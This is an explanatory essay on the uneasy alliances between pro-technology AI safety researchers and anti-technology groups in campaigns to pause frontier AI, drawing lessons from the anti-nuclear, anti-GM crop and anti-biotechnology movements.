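# Pro-technology safety researchers and anti-technology allies in campaigns to pause AI

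## Who is in a pause coalition and why its members distrust each other

A pause coalition is a loose collection of people and groups that want to slow or halt the development of the most capable AI systems. Its best-known members are researchers who think that advanced AI could kill everyone. They have marched, lobbied and signed statements with artists, trade unionists, religious and nationalist conservatives, environmental campaigners, and activists concerned mainly with AI's current effects on people. Members share the demand but few of the beliefs behind it. Some think technological progress is about the best thing that has ever happened to humanity, while others think it took a seriously harmful turn some time ago.

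Much of the distrust comes from the researchers' own history. Many of the people who first argued that AI could end humanity were enthusiastic about technology, and a few had set out to build the kind of machine they now want governments to ban.

### The terms of the argument

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a frontier system can become ordinary software within a few years. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, credits the statistician I. J. Good with the first clear account, in 1965, of how such a machine might arrive abruptly. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that beat people at every such task could design a better machine than people can, and an "intelligence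 explosion" would follow.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Older fears of extinction focused on the deaths of everyone now alive. One speaker in an interview in Mindplex, a futurist magazine, argues that the newer concept shifted the emphasis to lost potential. A campaigner who considers lost potential the main harm can regard a world that permanently gives up advanced technology as a catastrophe, even if nobody dies as a result.

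A pause is a halt to the development of more powerful frontier AI, usually under an international treaty that lasts until safety conditions are met. PauseAI, a network of local organisations that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, is the group most closely tied to the demand. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* quotes its aim as a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems". A halt to training would leave today's chatbots and image generators running. For its London march in February 2026, PauseAI (2026) asked only that the heads of the leading companies publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international regulation.

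Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley seems to have been the first to use the word, in 1957. The broader "pro-technology" group includes many people who would never call themselves transhumanists. Its members believe that technological progress is good by default, but that AI which could cause extinction is an exception.

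### Researchers who wanted advanced AI before they feared it

The fear that machine intelligence threatens humanity is older than transhumanism. A timeline by Muehlhauser (2012) dates it to 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler warned of the threat in *Darwin among the Machines* and recommended giving up machine technology altogether. The people who revived the fear in the 1990s, by contrast, favored technology.

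They met through the Extropians, a circle of mostly libertarian futurists. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. More's principles for the movement included "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism". Bostrom thinks the Institute's email list probably mattered more than its conferences. *A double feature on the Extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Bostrom among the prominent members, along with the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky. More later wrote a "Proactionary Principle" in opposition to the precautionary principle, which asks people to hold back a new technology while its dangers are uncertain. In a comment at Roots of Progress, a newsletter, he calls the precautionary principle "disastrous". Part of this circle ended up applying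 that same principle to AI, by demanding that training stop until someone can show that AI is safe.

The list's members were already arguing about minds far superior to their own. In September 1998, Finney (1998) discussed the analogy that a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect, and asked whether it meant that people could predict nothing about such beings.

Yudkowsky discovered transhumanism through Ed Regis's humorous book about the scene, according to the New Statesman (2025), and took the idea of the Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence transforms everything, from the novelist Vernor Vinge. He wanted to start building it rather than keep talking about it, and in April 1999 *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) announced an email list for people who wanted to bring it about "as fast as possible". He vetted every subscriber and banned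 certain subjects, including whether a future is desirable in principle and, apart from brief citations, ethics. He referred anyone who wanted to discuss those subjects back to the Extropians.

Two further ventures followed within sixteen months. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki, dates the first message on SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), a mailing list about transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risk, to 6 February 2000. On 27 July that year, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and for two decades one of the main centres of worry about AI. Its mission in its tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". An early notice, which survives in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives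 tax-exempt status*, is blunter about the long-term purpose, which was to "directly implement the Singularity" by building software that could rewrite and improve itself. "Friendly" meant benevolent, so the Institute planned for safety from the start, but it still intended to build self-improving AI.

Yudkowsky described how he changed his mind in a series of essays in 2008. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he says he grew up believing that scientists and engineers were the good side and that their opponents were the sort of people who had once resisted smallpox vaccination and steam engines. At nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a rebuttal of the environmentalists who predicted mass famine and of the anti-biotechnology campaigner Jeremy Rifkin. In 1997 or 1998, during an argument about molecular nanotechnology (machines that would assemble matter atom by atom), he realized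 for the first time that a technology could wipe out everyone. He concluded that AI had to be developed quickly, before nanotechnology, which was what he already wanted.

The real break came later, when Yudkowsky stopped picturing intelligence as something like a human mind and came to see it as a process that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes, as he describes in *My Naturalistic Awakening*. Such a process can steer toward any goal it is given with equal skill. He concluded that the goal system he had designed in 1997 would have killed the whole species for no purpose, turning everything within reach into computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. Yudkowsky and Ruby, in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, place the last step in this change in 2003.

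He is recalling these events from memory and warns that he is unsure of their order and even of the years. The 1999 announcement and the 2000 mission do confirm where he began, and they help explain which views he kept. He gave up the plan to build a superintelligence quickly but kept his hope for what a safe one might do. In 2008 he still thought his childhood picture of technology's opponents had been roughly right, and some of the people it describes are now potential allies.

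A transhumanist background like his is more common among the founders of the field than among the people who protest for a pause. Bostrom also came from transhumanism, having co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. But Holly Elmore, who led PauseAI's American branch when Transformer surveyed the field, came from animal welfare, and many others came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

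### The allies and what they want to restrict

Safety researchers look for allies because they are few. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that they sounded the alarm before they had built a coalition that could turn public anxiety into political action. The difference in numbers is visible at street level. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that about 300 people attended a joint London event in February 2026, where a PauseAI protest the summer before had drawn a few dozen. That is still tiny for a London demonstration. The groups on offer as allies differ a good deal in what they oppose:

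- Artists and performers object to companies that train models on their work without permission and then sell a cheap substitute for it. Actors worry about digital copies of their faces and voices. They would restrict unlicensed training, and many would restrict the generators too.
- Unions object to employers who use AI to replace workers or to watch them, and would put limits into contracts and labour law. Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026), which comes from a minor website and needs better confirmation, puts the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, in a coalition against superintelligence.
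- Religious conservatives object to machines that take the place of persons, as an offence against human dignity. National conservatives add a dislike of the power that technology companies have over families and the country. Both would prohibit superintelligence, and often chatbots that act as companions to children.
- Environmental critics object to the electricity, water and land that data centres use. Degrowth critics, who want rich economies to consume less overall, object to the expansion itself. Either would restrict data centres, whatever the computers inside are for.
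- AI ethics activists are campaigners and scholars who focus on present harms such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated power. They would restrict systems already in use. Some also blame the race for advanced AI on a cluster of ideologies, transhumanism among them, for which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL.

Only some of these targets overlap with the training of frontier models. Plenty of people who fear superintelligence don't object to image generators, which are fairly narrow tools, but for an illustrator who has lost her commissions, image generators are the whole problem.

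"Anti-technology ally" is shorthand for a coalition member whose objections reach well beyond frontier AI, and many of the people it describes reject it. An illustrator in the coalition may work on a tablet all day. A union that bargains over AI usually wants a say in how employers introduce it, and a town that refuses a data centre may have no view on software at all. Safety campaigners object to a similar label, "anti-AI". When Transformer published its guide, readers from PauseAI complained that they were being called this. One wrote that they were "anti-AGI", meaning opposed to AI that matches people in all areas, and that this was completely different. Transformer amended the article to clarify that not all the groups oppose all forms of AI. PauseAI says that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists.

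### Four worries among safety researchers

Researchers who are hesitant about these alliances tend to conflate several worries. Separating these worries is useful because a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

Over-breadth is the danger that a campaign against one technology ends up restricting many useful ones. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky cites an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year by screening out harmful medicines, but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. The range is wide and rests on a single source, so it proves little about drug regulation, but the example shows why a pro-technology person is nervous around people who want more things banned. The people harmed by the lack of a drug are harder to identify than those harmed by a bad one. Over-breadth may also reduce support for the campaign.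 *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against a general anti-AI stance for this reason. A coalition that requires a position on AI art or military drones loses everyone who takes the other position.

Another source of distrust is that a pause might never end. Safety researchers picture a pause that lifts once people know how to control the systems in question. Someone who objects to AI on religious or ecological grounds has no reason to accept that test, and the coalition that wins a ban may well have a say in lifting it. To a transhumanist who expects advanced AI to cure diseases and slow ageing, every year of delay means more deaths, and a permanent ban might mean a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. No treaty to pause AI exists yet, so any evidence about how long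 one would last has to come from campaigns against other technologies.

Another worry is that campaigners who spend months beside people with a popular but weak argument may start to repeat it, or stop correcting it, and that the public may lose track of who believes what. Critics use the term "conflationary alliance" for an alliance that unites around a word or slogan its members understand differently, and "AI" is probably one such word. People who try to explain superintelligence complain that listeners keep picturing a somewhat better chatbot, and they fear that more talk of present harms would make this worse. Defenders of broad coalitions answer that a speaker can easily be honest by saying that she mainly fears extinction and also wants to ally with artists who have lost work. They are probably right, but loyalties can distort judgement in the other direction too. Yudkowsky recalls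 in his memoir that he was slow to take the dangers of technology seriously partly because doing so felt like joining people he despised.

Finally, a coalition can win laws that don't slow the development of dangerous systems. A law on licensing artwork would change what goes into an image generator, and a local ban on data centres might just move construction elsewhere. Neither would necessarily slow the training of a frontier model. The measures that worried researchers think would help are drastic, such as limits on private ownership of AI chips or an agreement with China to stop, and politicians are unlikely to adopt them to solve some other problem. Supporters of a pause can partly answer this objection by pointing out that "pause" names a specific policy, which is harder to distort than a vague goal. But it becomes easier to distort when nobody defines which systems it covers. Intelligibberish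 criticises the declaration against superintelligence for not specifying which models would count and who would decide.

### The allies' own worry

Anti-technology allies also distrust the transhumanists. An ally who looks into the history above can reasonably ask whether transhumanists only want to delay the technology the ally opposes and build it later.

Suspicion of the pro-technology members rests on public statements. The Singularity Institute announced that it meant to build a superintelligence, and PauseAI calls the pause it demands "temporary". Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* argues that leading transhumanists are the wrong people to listen to on AI safety, and cites Yudkowsky's early claim that his team would probably have a superintelligence by about 2008 or 2010. On the *Financial Times* podcast Tech Tonic, both Gebru and Connor Leahy explained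 why the Extropians' continuing influence worries them. Leahy runs the AI company from which the campaign group ControlAI grew, and he campaigns about extinction himself, so the unease about transhumanism extends beyond the ethics side.

Ordinary marchers notice the tension too. PauseAI organised the London protest with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns on existing harms. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, the blogger sayyesdono complained that speakers and organisers had hyped AI as transformative and suggested how great it could be "with moderation", which the blogger considered the worst possible basis for a popular front. One blog post cannot show how many others in the crowd agreed, but it illustrates the difficulty of addressing both groups. Telling people that the campaign wants AI's benefits, safely, reassures techno-optimists but alarms those who do not want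 AI at all.

"Only a delay" can mean very different lengths of time. Some safety advocates want a pause until specific tests are passed, others for a generation, and others indefinitely. Anti-technology allies may lose little by cooperating with any of them while companies are still racing ahead, because the disagreement matters only once someone proposes to start again, unless it comes up earlier over the wording of a demand. *Strange Bedfellows* (2026), another account from an obscure site, reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, organised a left-right campaign to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. A safety researcher may regard the scientific condition as the one that counts, but the condition of public support gives the allies a way to go on refusing after the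 scientists are satisfied.

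## The anti-nuclear and anti-GM movements as precedents

Nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops both stalled in rich countries while large movements campaigned against them. People who argue about pausing AI cite both cases. Some who fear extinction from AI think the campaigners did real harm by blocking useful and fairly safe technologies. Others, and sometimes the same people, see the campaigns as evidence that a small movement can beat a rich industry. Both views rest on the assumption that activists caused the stall, which is doubtful for nuclear power in the United States.

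### How the Sierra Club turned against nuclear power

Nuclear power began with a good reputation. According to The Conversation's *Can environmentalists learn to love or just tolerate nuclear power*, the American press promised cheap power, electric cars and cancer cures after the Second World War, and President Eisenhower gave some of these hopes official backing in 1953 with his "Atoms for Peace" programme. Conservationists also liked reactors because, unlike hydroelectric dams, they did not require flooding canyons. David Brower, executive director of the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, had once recommended building reactors instead of a dam at Echo Park. He later called this being "guilty of compromise" (Schrepfer, 1992, *Diablo Canyon and the Transformation of the Sierra Club, 1965-1985*).

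The Sierra Club's early campaigns were about protecting scenery. When Pacific Gas and Electric planned a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, David Pesonen, a part-time editor at the Club, objected to both the site and nuclear power itself. The board opposed the plant only because it would spoil the coast, and Pesonen left to form his own organisation. The company withdrew in 1964, after it emerged that the plant would sit over the San Andreas Fault. FoundSF's *Battle for Bodega Bay* describes this as the first significant citizens' battle over nuclear power.

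The company then bought land at Nipomo Dunes, which the Club wanted as a park. William Siri, the Club's president and a biophysicist who considered nuclear power vital and safe, negotiated a trade in which the company would give up the dunes if the Club accepted a reactor at Diablo Canyon, further up the coast. In May 1966 the Club's board agreed by 9 to 1, with two abstentions, and the Sierra Club Bulletin (1967) printed the resolution for members the next February.

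Frederick Eissler, a teacher, cast the only vote against, arguing that recommending a site meant approving a dangerous machine. Siri and a local leader had described the canyon to the board as a "treeless slot", though neither had been inside it, and photographs soon showed members its large oaks. When Eissler asked Siri to mail members an article on radioactive contamination, Siri refused, saying that few of them knew enough science to judge it. According to FoundSF's *Anti-Nuclear, Anti-War Politics in the 1970s-80s*, the president also forbade local chapters from opposing the plant, so members in San Luis Obispo formed a separate group to oppose it.

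Brower took Eissler's side, lost the struggle for the board and resigned in 1969. He and his allies founded Friends of the Earth, which made opposition to economic growth central to its programme. At a meeting in France in 1971, it called for a moratorium on nuclear power until someone could prove reactors safe and find a way to isolate the waste from the environment for about a thousand years. On paper, this was a conditional pause much like the one AI campaigners now ask for.

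The Club itself moved more slowly, and its directors voted twice in 1972 not to oppose nuclear power. Two pieces of news then changed the argument. Federal hearings in 1972 and 1973 revealed that official assurances about the emergency cooling system, which is meant to flood an overheating core with water, rested on computer models that nobody had tested in a working plant. In November 1973 the *Los Angeles Times* reported a fault about two and a half miles from the half-built Diablo Canyon reactors. Geologists judged the fault capable of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, but engineers had designed the plant for 6.75.

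In 1974 the board voted to oppose new fission reactors. According to the text Schrepfer quotes, the opposition would last until the safety problems were solved and there were policies to deal with "energy over-use and unnecessary economic growth". Engineers could in principle meet the safety condition but not the one about economic growth, so people who wanted very different things could vote for the same resolution.

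The Sierra Club's opposition to nuclear power then widened. In 1974 the Club still accepted plants that were running or under construction, a position its members backed by 69 to 27 per cent. In May 1979, weeks after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the board opposed a licence for Diablo Canyon and recommended a phased closure of every commercial fission plant. In 1986 the Club added that nobody should pursue fusion reactors for electricity "at this time", citing tritium releases, decommissioning and cost. Its policy page, *Nuclear Power*, still includes all of these positions. The Club readopted the 1974 resolution in May 2024, in an amended form that no longer mentions economic growth.

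A group that began by objecting to one site ended up opposing most of a field, including a technology that nobody had yet made work, which is close to what safety researchers mean by over-breadth. But the directors changed course in response to an untested safety system, an unmapped fault and a meltdown, and they exempted research reactors and "safe and proper" fusion research. Siri's confidence looks no better in hindsight than Eissler's alarm. Siri expected a meltdown within twenty-five years and thought the public would soon go back to watching baseball.

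### Fear of the bomb

Opposition to reactors drew heavily on fear of nuclear weapons. Brower's distrust began with weapons testing, and in the late 1950s he told audiences to look at their children taking cover under their school desks. The hydrogen bomb tests of the 1950s also began to reveal what radioactive fallout did to health, which taught the public to fear contamination from any source. According to The Conversation, regulators eventually concluded that Three Mile Island had minimal effects on health, yet the protests against nuclear weapons in the early 1980s strengthened fear of reactors.

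Nuclear power and nuclear weapons share materials, so the association between them had a basis, though many marchers would have struggled to say how strong it was. Defenders of nuclear power tend to treat the association as a confusion, since a power reactor can't explode like a bomb. But the 1974 resolution mentioned the diversion of reactor material to weapons, and Friends of the Earth argued that there was "no peaceful atom", pointing out that in 1981 the Reagan administration endorsed extracting weapons-grade plutonium from spent civilian fuel.

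By the late 1970s, groups that favoured direct action led the anti-nuclear protests. The Abalone Alliance, formed in June 1977, modelled its attempts to occupy the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant on a nine-month occupation at Wyhl in West Germany. It took its name from the shellfish that warm water from the plant would kill. About 40,000 people rallied against the plant in June 1979, but Pacific Gas and Electric finished building it.

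### Germany's phase-out and its cost

German protesters got much further. They had opposed individual nuclear sites since the 1970s, and the Green Party grew out of that movement. Fallout from the Chernobyl disaster reached much of the country in 1986. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998, banned new reactors and negotiated the closure of the existing ones by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later postponed the last closure into the 2030s. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, an estimated 250,000 people demonstrated across Germany. Within about two months, the government had returned to the earlier timetable and permanently shut eight of the seventeen reactors. The last reactors closed in April 2023.

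In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated the cost of the reactor closures between 2011 and 2017. Germany more than doubled its renewable capacity over the same years, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Instead, they trained a machine learning model on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and power plants, and used it to predict how much each plant would have produced with and without the phase-out. They could more plausibly attribute the difference between the two predictions to the policy because politics had forced the closures, not a change in the reactors' economics.

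Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha found that coal plants and net imports replaced most of the output lost in Germany's nuclear phase-out. Total coal generation in Germany stayed roughly flat over the period, so the harm came mainly from coal that the country could otherwise have stopped burning. Their working paper put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from deaths due to air pollution. *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, repeated the paper's figure of 1,100 excess deaths a year. The journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution deaths. Even at that cost, a government would still have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out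 was worthwhile.

The design has two weaknesses. The researchers had hourly output for individual plants only from 2015, after most of the closures they studied, and they inferred deaths from pollution levels instead of counting them. Still, even the lower end of the published range is a large annual loss. A later preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, also uses hourly generation data and finds that the closures led to avoidable carbon emissions. Yet in a 2015 survey that Jarvis and colleagues cite, more than 81 per cent of German residents favoured the phase-out.

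This result is alarming for a pro-technology reader. A democratic movement won, its policy probably killed a good many people, and the public stayed content because deaths from coal smoke are hard to see. However, the harm in Germany came from closing plants that were already running, whereas a pause on AI training would spare existing models and so is more like the Sierra Club's position of 1974. Halting new construction also does harm, but nobody can measure it from hourly operating records, because the plants were never built.

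### How much activists had to do with the American decline

American utilities ordered 38 reactors in 1972, 37 in 1973 and 33 in 1974, according to a table in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978). They ordered four in 1975 and three in 1976, and cancelled sixteen in those two years. Orders collapsed well before the Three Mile Island accident, and before the mass protests at Diablo Canyon.

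One explanation for the nuclear industry's troubles is that utilities no longer needed the power. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in a blog post on whether Three Mile Island was to blame, point out that electricity demand grew by about 7 per cent a year until the early 1970s, but by only around 3 per cent after the oil shocks. Utilities normally keep 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than peak demand, but that margin rose to 27 per cent in 1974 and 35 per cent in 1975, and stayed at 30 per cent or more until at least 1984. Interest rates reached about 20 per cent around 1980, which is ruinous for a project that takes a decade to earn anything. Builders had made matters worse by starting some reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete.

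By September 1974, utilities had already deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to a count quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, which attributes the deferrals to shrinking markets and a shortage of money. About 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations came before 1979.

That last figure is good evidence against the claim Koomey and Hultman set out to test, that Three Mile Island was to blame. It is much weaker evidence that activists were not to blame, because they had been working through hearings and courts for years before the accident. Montgomery and Quirk, economists at Caltech, studied those years and concluded that costs rose until 1970 mainly because of bottlenecks among builders, suppliers and regulators. They attributed the rise after 1970 mainly to changes brought about by "interveners" (outside parties who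 contest a licence), including environmental reviews, antitrust reviews and tougher safety standards. Reported building costs rose from roughly $150 per kilowatt for plants that opened around 1970 to $560 in 1976, while general prices rose by about two-thirds. The early figures are too low, because manufacturers had sold the first large plants at fixed prices and absorbed the losses. Montgomery and Quirk gave a historical narrative rather than a statistical test because they thought the data too poor for one.

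Later evidence supports them on the importance of regulation. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* reports that the number of federal guides on acceptable reactor design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. It also cites a 2016 comparison by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, in which reactors under construction during the Three Mile Island accident cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. Those costs exclude interest, so expensive borrowing can't explain the gap, and rebuilding to meet new rules probably explains much of it. But some of the new rules were justified, because the accident had shown that the old ones were not good enough, and a regulator might have tightened them without any protesters.

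Even supporters of nuclear power disagree about how much to blame the anti-nuclear movement. Devanney, in *The anti nukes scuppered nuclear*, argues that costs had already made American reactors uneconomic by 1975, when what he considers the first protest against nuclear power as such took place at Wyhl. That date holds only if Pesonen's booklet and the 1971 call for a moratorium are left out. Evidence from other countries is also inconclusive. Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution* reports that costs rose much more slowly in France, West Germany and Canada than in America, which suggests that something about American regulation was at fault. But Koomey and Hultman stress that France and Germany had cost overruns without an accident like Three Mile Island.

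Weak demand probably stopped the reactor orders, and regulation, which activists had helped to tighten, then made it harder for the industry to recover. Orders fell from 33 to four within a year, which is too abrupt to be explained by a slow accumulation of rules but fits utilities discovering that they had overbuilt. If this is right, the American case supports neither the claim that protest can destroy a healthy industry nor critics' claim that protesters caused the whole loss of American nuclear power.

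### Europe's moratorium on GM crops

GM crops are the better example of a technology that activists stopped. *Go Mobilize Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI* (Harrison, 2023), based on research from a summer programme, is the fullest account of the European protests written with AI in mind. Scientists had produced the first GM plant by 1982, and companies were selling GM crops by 1992. Green groups had asked for regulation since the 1980s, but in the middle of that decade most Europeans hardly knew what the technology was.

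Opposition to GM crops rose between 1996 and 1999, from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece. Mad cow disease became a scandal in March 1996, the month that GM crops arrived in Europe, and in February 1997 scientists announced Dolly, the cloned sheep. Neither had any logical connection with modified maize, but newspapers grew hostile to GM crops and campaigners were ready.

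In 1997 several governments banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. Friends of the Earth and others pressed supermarkets to drop GM ingredients. The British chain Iceland did so in March 1998, and the other big European chains followed by the spring of 1999. In June 1999 five member states refused to approve any new GM products, which stopped approvals across the Union because the process needed their cooperation. No law imposed this "de facto" moratorium, but no new crop was approved until about 2002.

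Activists also destroyed GM research trials, often secretly, to make experiments more expensive. One British wheat trial needed an extra £180,000 of security. European GM field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

The anti-GM coalition included environmental organisations, consumer groups, farmers and religious groups. Harrison rejects the description of it as an "unholy alliance" between environmentalists and businesses seeking protection from competitors, because the farmers had reasons besides money. The coalition also had allies in office, including Greens and Christian Democrats, and could pressure one national government at a time. Transhumanists at the time faced similar mixtures of opponents in the disputes over cloning and nanotechnology.

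Europe's halt on GM approvals lasted about three years, but its effects lasted much longer. By 2018 European farmers grew less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops, against more than 70 million in the United States. This precedent supports the fear that a pause on AI could become permanent. But the public was much more supportive of genetic engineering in medicine, where patients could see the benefits.

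### Harrison's study and the two lessons people draw

Harrison wanted to know whether protests could bring about an American pause on AI within about five years, and how protesters should pursue one. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops and another ten on research into social movements, and he surveyed six historians of GM crops. He disclosed that he had joined AI protests himself. He chose GM crops partly because, like AI in 2023, they had never had a disaster comparable to Fukushima.

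Some of his findings were encouraging for campaigners. The anti-GM movement had won a great deal of press with small stunts, and he found no marches of tens of thousands. The biotechnology companies had lost despite probably spending more on lobbying than AI companies did in 2023. The main obstacle for AI protesters was that no party in power supported a pause. He advised them to talk less about probabilities of extinction and more about injustice, since anti-GM campaigners had named a villain ("Monsatan", for the seed company Monsanto) while AI protesters tended to blame an abstract "arms race". He thought artists would make good allies and AI ethics groups difficult ones, because a diverse coalition helps only if its members don't fight each other.

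*Efficacy of AI Activism*, a companion piece by Harrison (2023), roughly estimates how much protest mattered in several cases, measured as the probability of the outcome with the protests minus its probability without them. He gave the GM moratorium 30 to 50 per cent and the German phase-out 10 to 30 per cent. These are personal judgements, made after two to four hours of reading per case except the GM one, and he asked experts to correct him. The German range seems low if the Green Party counts as a product of the protests, and fair if only the 2011 marches count.

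A bigger weakness is that Harrison picked cases where protest accompanied a success. Such cases can show that it is possible to stop a technology, but not how often campaigns fail. The comparison of lobbying budgets is also from 2023, and Harrison expected it to become outdated quickly.

Harrison deliberately left out whether the protesters had been right, but his readers raised the question. One commenter on *Go Mobilize* wrote that Europe had overregulated GM crops, that nearly everyone with a doctorate in plant biology would agree this was a mistake, and that it was odd to study the campaign without mentioning it. Harrison agreed that Europe had overregulated. Another reader, Oscar Delaney, suggested tallying which movements had been right in hindsight, and guessed that the opponents of GM crops and nuclear power had been wrong and the opponents of fossil fuels right. The psychologist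 Geoffrey Miller, who more or less supports nuclear power, GM crops and geoengineering, commented on the companion piece that it felt strange at first to learn from people who had fought them. He decided that campaigners could borrow the tactics without adopting the goals.

Gideon Futerman, an organiser who had given Harrison comments on the companion piece, saw no evidence in the closest precedents that campaigners needed to soften their message. In a discussion of whether "pause" was too strong a word to win broad support, he replied that the successful movements had opposed their technologies outright. Anti-nuclear activists opposed nuclear energy, and the activists who stopped experiments in reflecting sunlight to cool the planet opposed the whole idea.

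Futerman's point is a problem for Miller's compromise. If these movements won because they rejected a technology wholesale, their tactics may be hard to separate from their over-breadth, and a campaign that praises most technology while opposing one kind may not inspire the same anger. But narrower campaigns have also had successes. American campaigners helped to win bans on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in the late 1970s without turning the public against refrigerators. The Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s asked for a halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and Harrison credits it with a 20 to 40 per cent effect on Reagan's change of direction. PauseAI's demand is closer in form to a weapons freeze than to a ban on GM crops.

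### Where the comparison with AI fails

As with GM crops, a few large companies were pushing a new and profitable technology on an uneasy public. But AI lacks several of the conditions that helped the anti-GM campaigners. Shoppers gained almost nothing from GM food, so they gave up little by refusing it, whereas many people use AI every day. A supermarket could replace an ingredient within months, but AI companies in 2023 were training models at a loss and did not depend on the next quarter's customers, so a boycott would have put little pressure on them.

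Governments also had more freedom to restrict GM crops than they have with AI. A country could ban GM maize without asking its rivals to do the same, and once a few had done so, companies preferred a single strict European rule to different national ones. An American state that restricted the training of frontier models might lose the companies to Texas. The United States might manage a temporary halt alone because of its influence over the supply of advanced chips, but a lasting one would probably need an international agreement. Nuclear power shows the limits of stopping a technology in only some countries. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* counts 420 working reactors worldwide in 1989 and 443 in 2019, when another 11 were under construction in China.

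The movements also differ in who is raising the alarm. When Delaney proposed his tally, Harrison answered that many AI researchers were protesting, whereas Greenpeace and farmers, not biotechnologists, had led the campaign against GM crops. He thought a closer match was the physicists who built the atomic bomb and then founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn about it. Having experts in the movement weakens the inference that opponents of AI must be mistaken because opponents of GM crops were, though it doesn't make the movement right.

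The case against the German phase-out also depends on knowing roughly how bad a nuclear accident can be. Jarvis and colleagues could compare deaths from coal smoke with estimates of accident risk, which were much smaller. No accepted estimate exists for the risk of extinction from superintelligence. Delaney said his tally would not move him much even if it showed that activists were usually wrong, because he found the direct arguments about AI quite strong. Someone who finds those arguments weak will expect a pause to cause harm, as the German phase-out did.

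## When transhumanists faced coalitions against biotechnology and nanotechnology, 1995 to 2005

Transhumanists first encountered left-right coalitions as opponents. Between 1995 and 2005, religious conservatives and left-wing activists both campaigned against gene patents and human cloning, and an environmental group asked governments to halt parts of nanotechnology. Transhumanists wanted most of this research to go faster.

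The transhumanist James Hughes called these opponents "bioLuddites" in his book *Citizen Cyborg*, after the English textile workers who smashed machines. He thought attitudes to changing the human body formed a new political axis that cut across left and right. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno used a less insulting word, "bioconservative", for much the same group. A 2012 review of his argument in Reason describes an uneasy alliance between moralising neoconservatives and egalitarian left-wingers, who feared for human dignity and equality.

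### Rifkin's coalitions against gene patents and cloning

The anti-biotechnology campaigner Jeremy Rifkin built several of these alliances. His Foundation on Economic Trends filed about six lawsuits a year, according to Time's *The Most Hated Man in Science*, and his targets included animal patents and outdoor experiments with modified bacteria. W. French Anderson, a gene-therapy researcher whom Rifkin had attacked, told the magazine that they agreed almost exactly in private. He thought the difference was that Rifkin would say whatever drew attention.

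In May 1995 Rifkin helped bring together nearly 200 religious leaders to oppose patents on human and animal life. They included Protestants, Jews, Buddhists, Hindus and Muslims, and Friend, in *An Introduction to Genes and Patents*, counts 91 Catholic bishops among about 185 signatories. The leaders accepted patents on genetic techniques and objected only to patents on the genes and animals themselves, as they explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Faiths Unite to Oppose Patents on Life Forms*. Kenneth Carder, a Methodist bishop, pointed out that the scientists who identified oxygen had never claimed to own it.

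Biotechnology companies replied that nobody would pay for risky medical research without patents. Alexander Capron, an ethicist who had run a presidential commission on the subject, accused the campaign of misusing people's deference to religious authority. *The potential for a bigger agenda* (1995), in the trade publication BioCentury, noted that Rifkin and some of the campaign's other leaders had opposed biotechnology for years, and suggested that they had recruited so many clergy partly by keeping some of their statements ambiguous. People now make roughly the same complaint about conflationary alliances.

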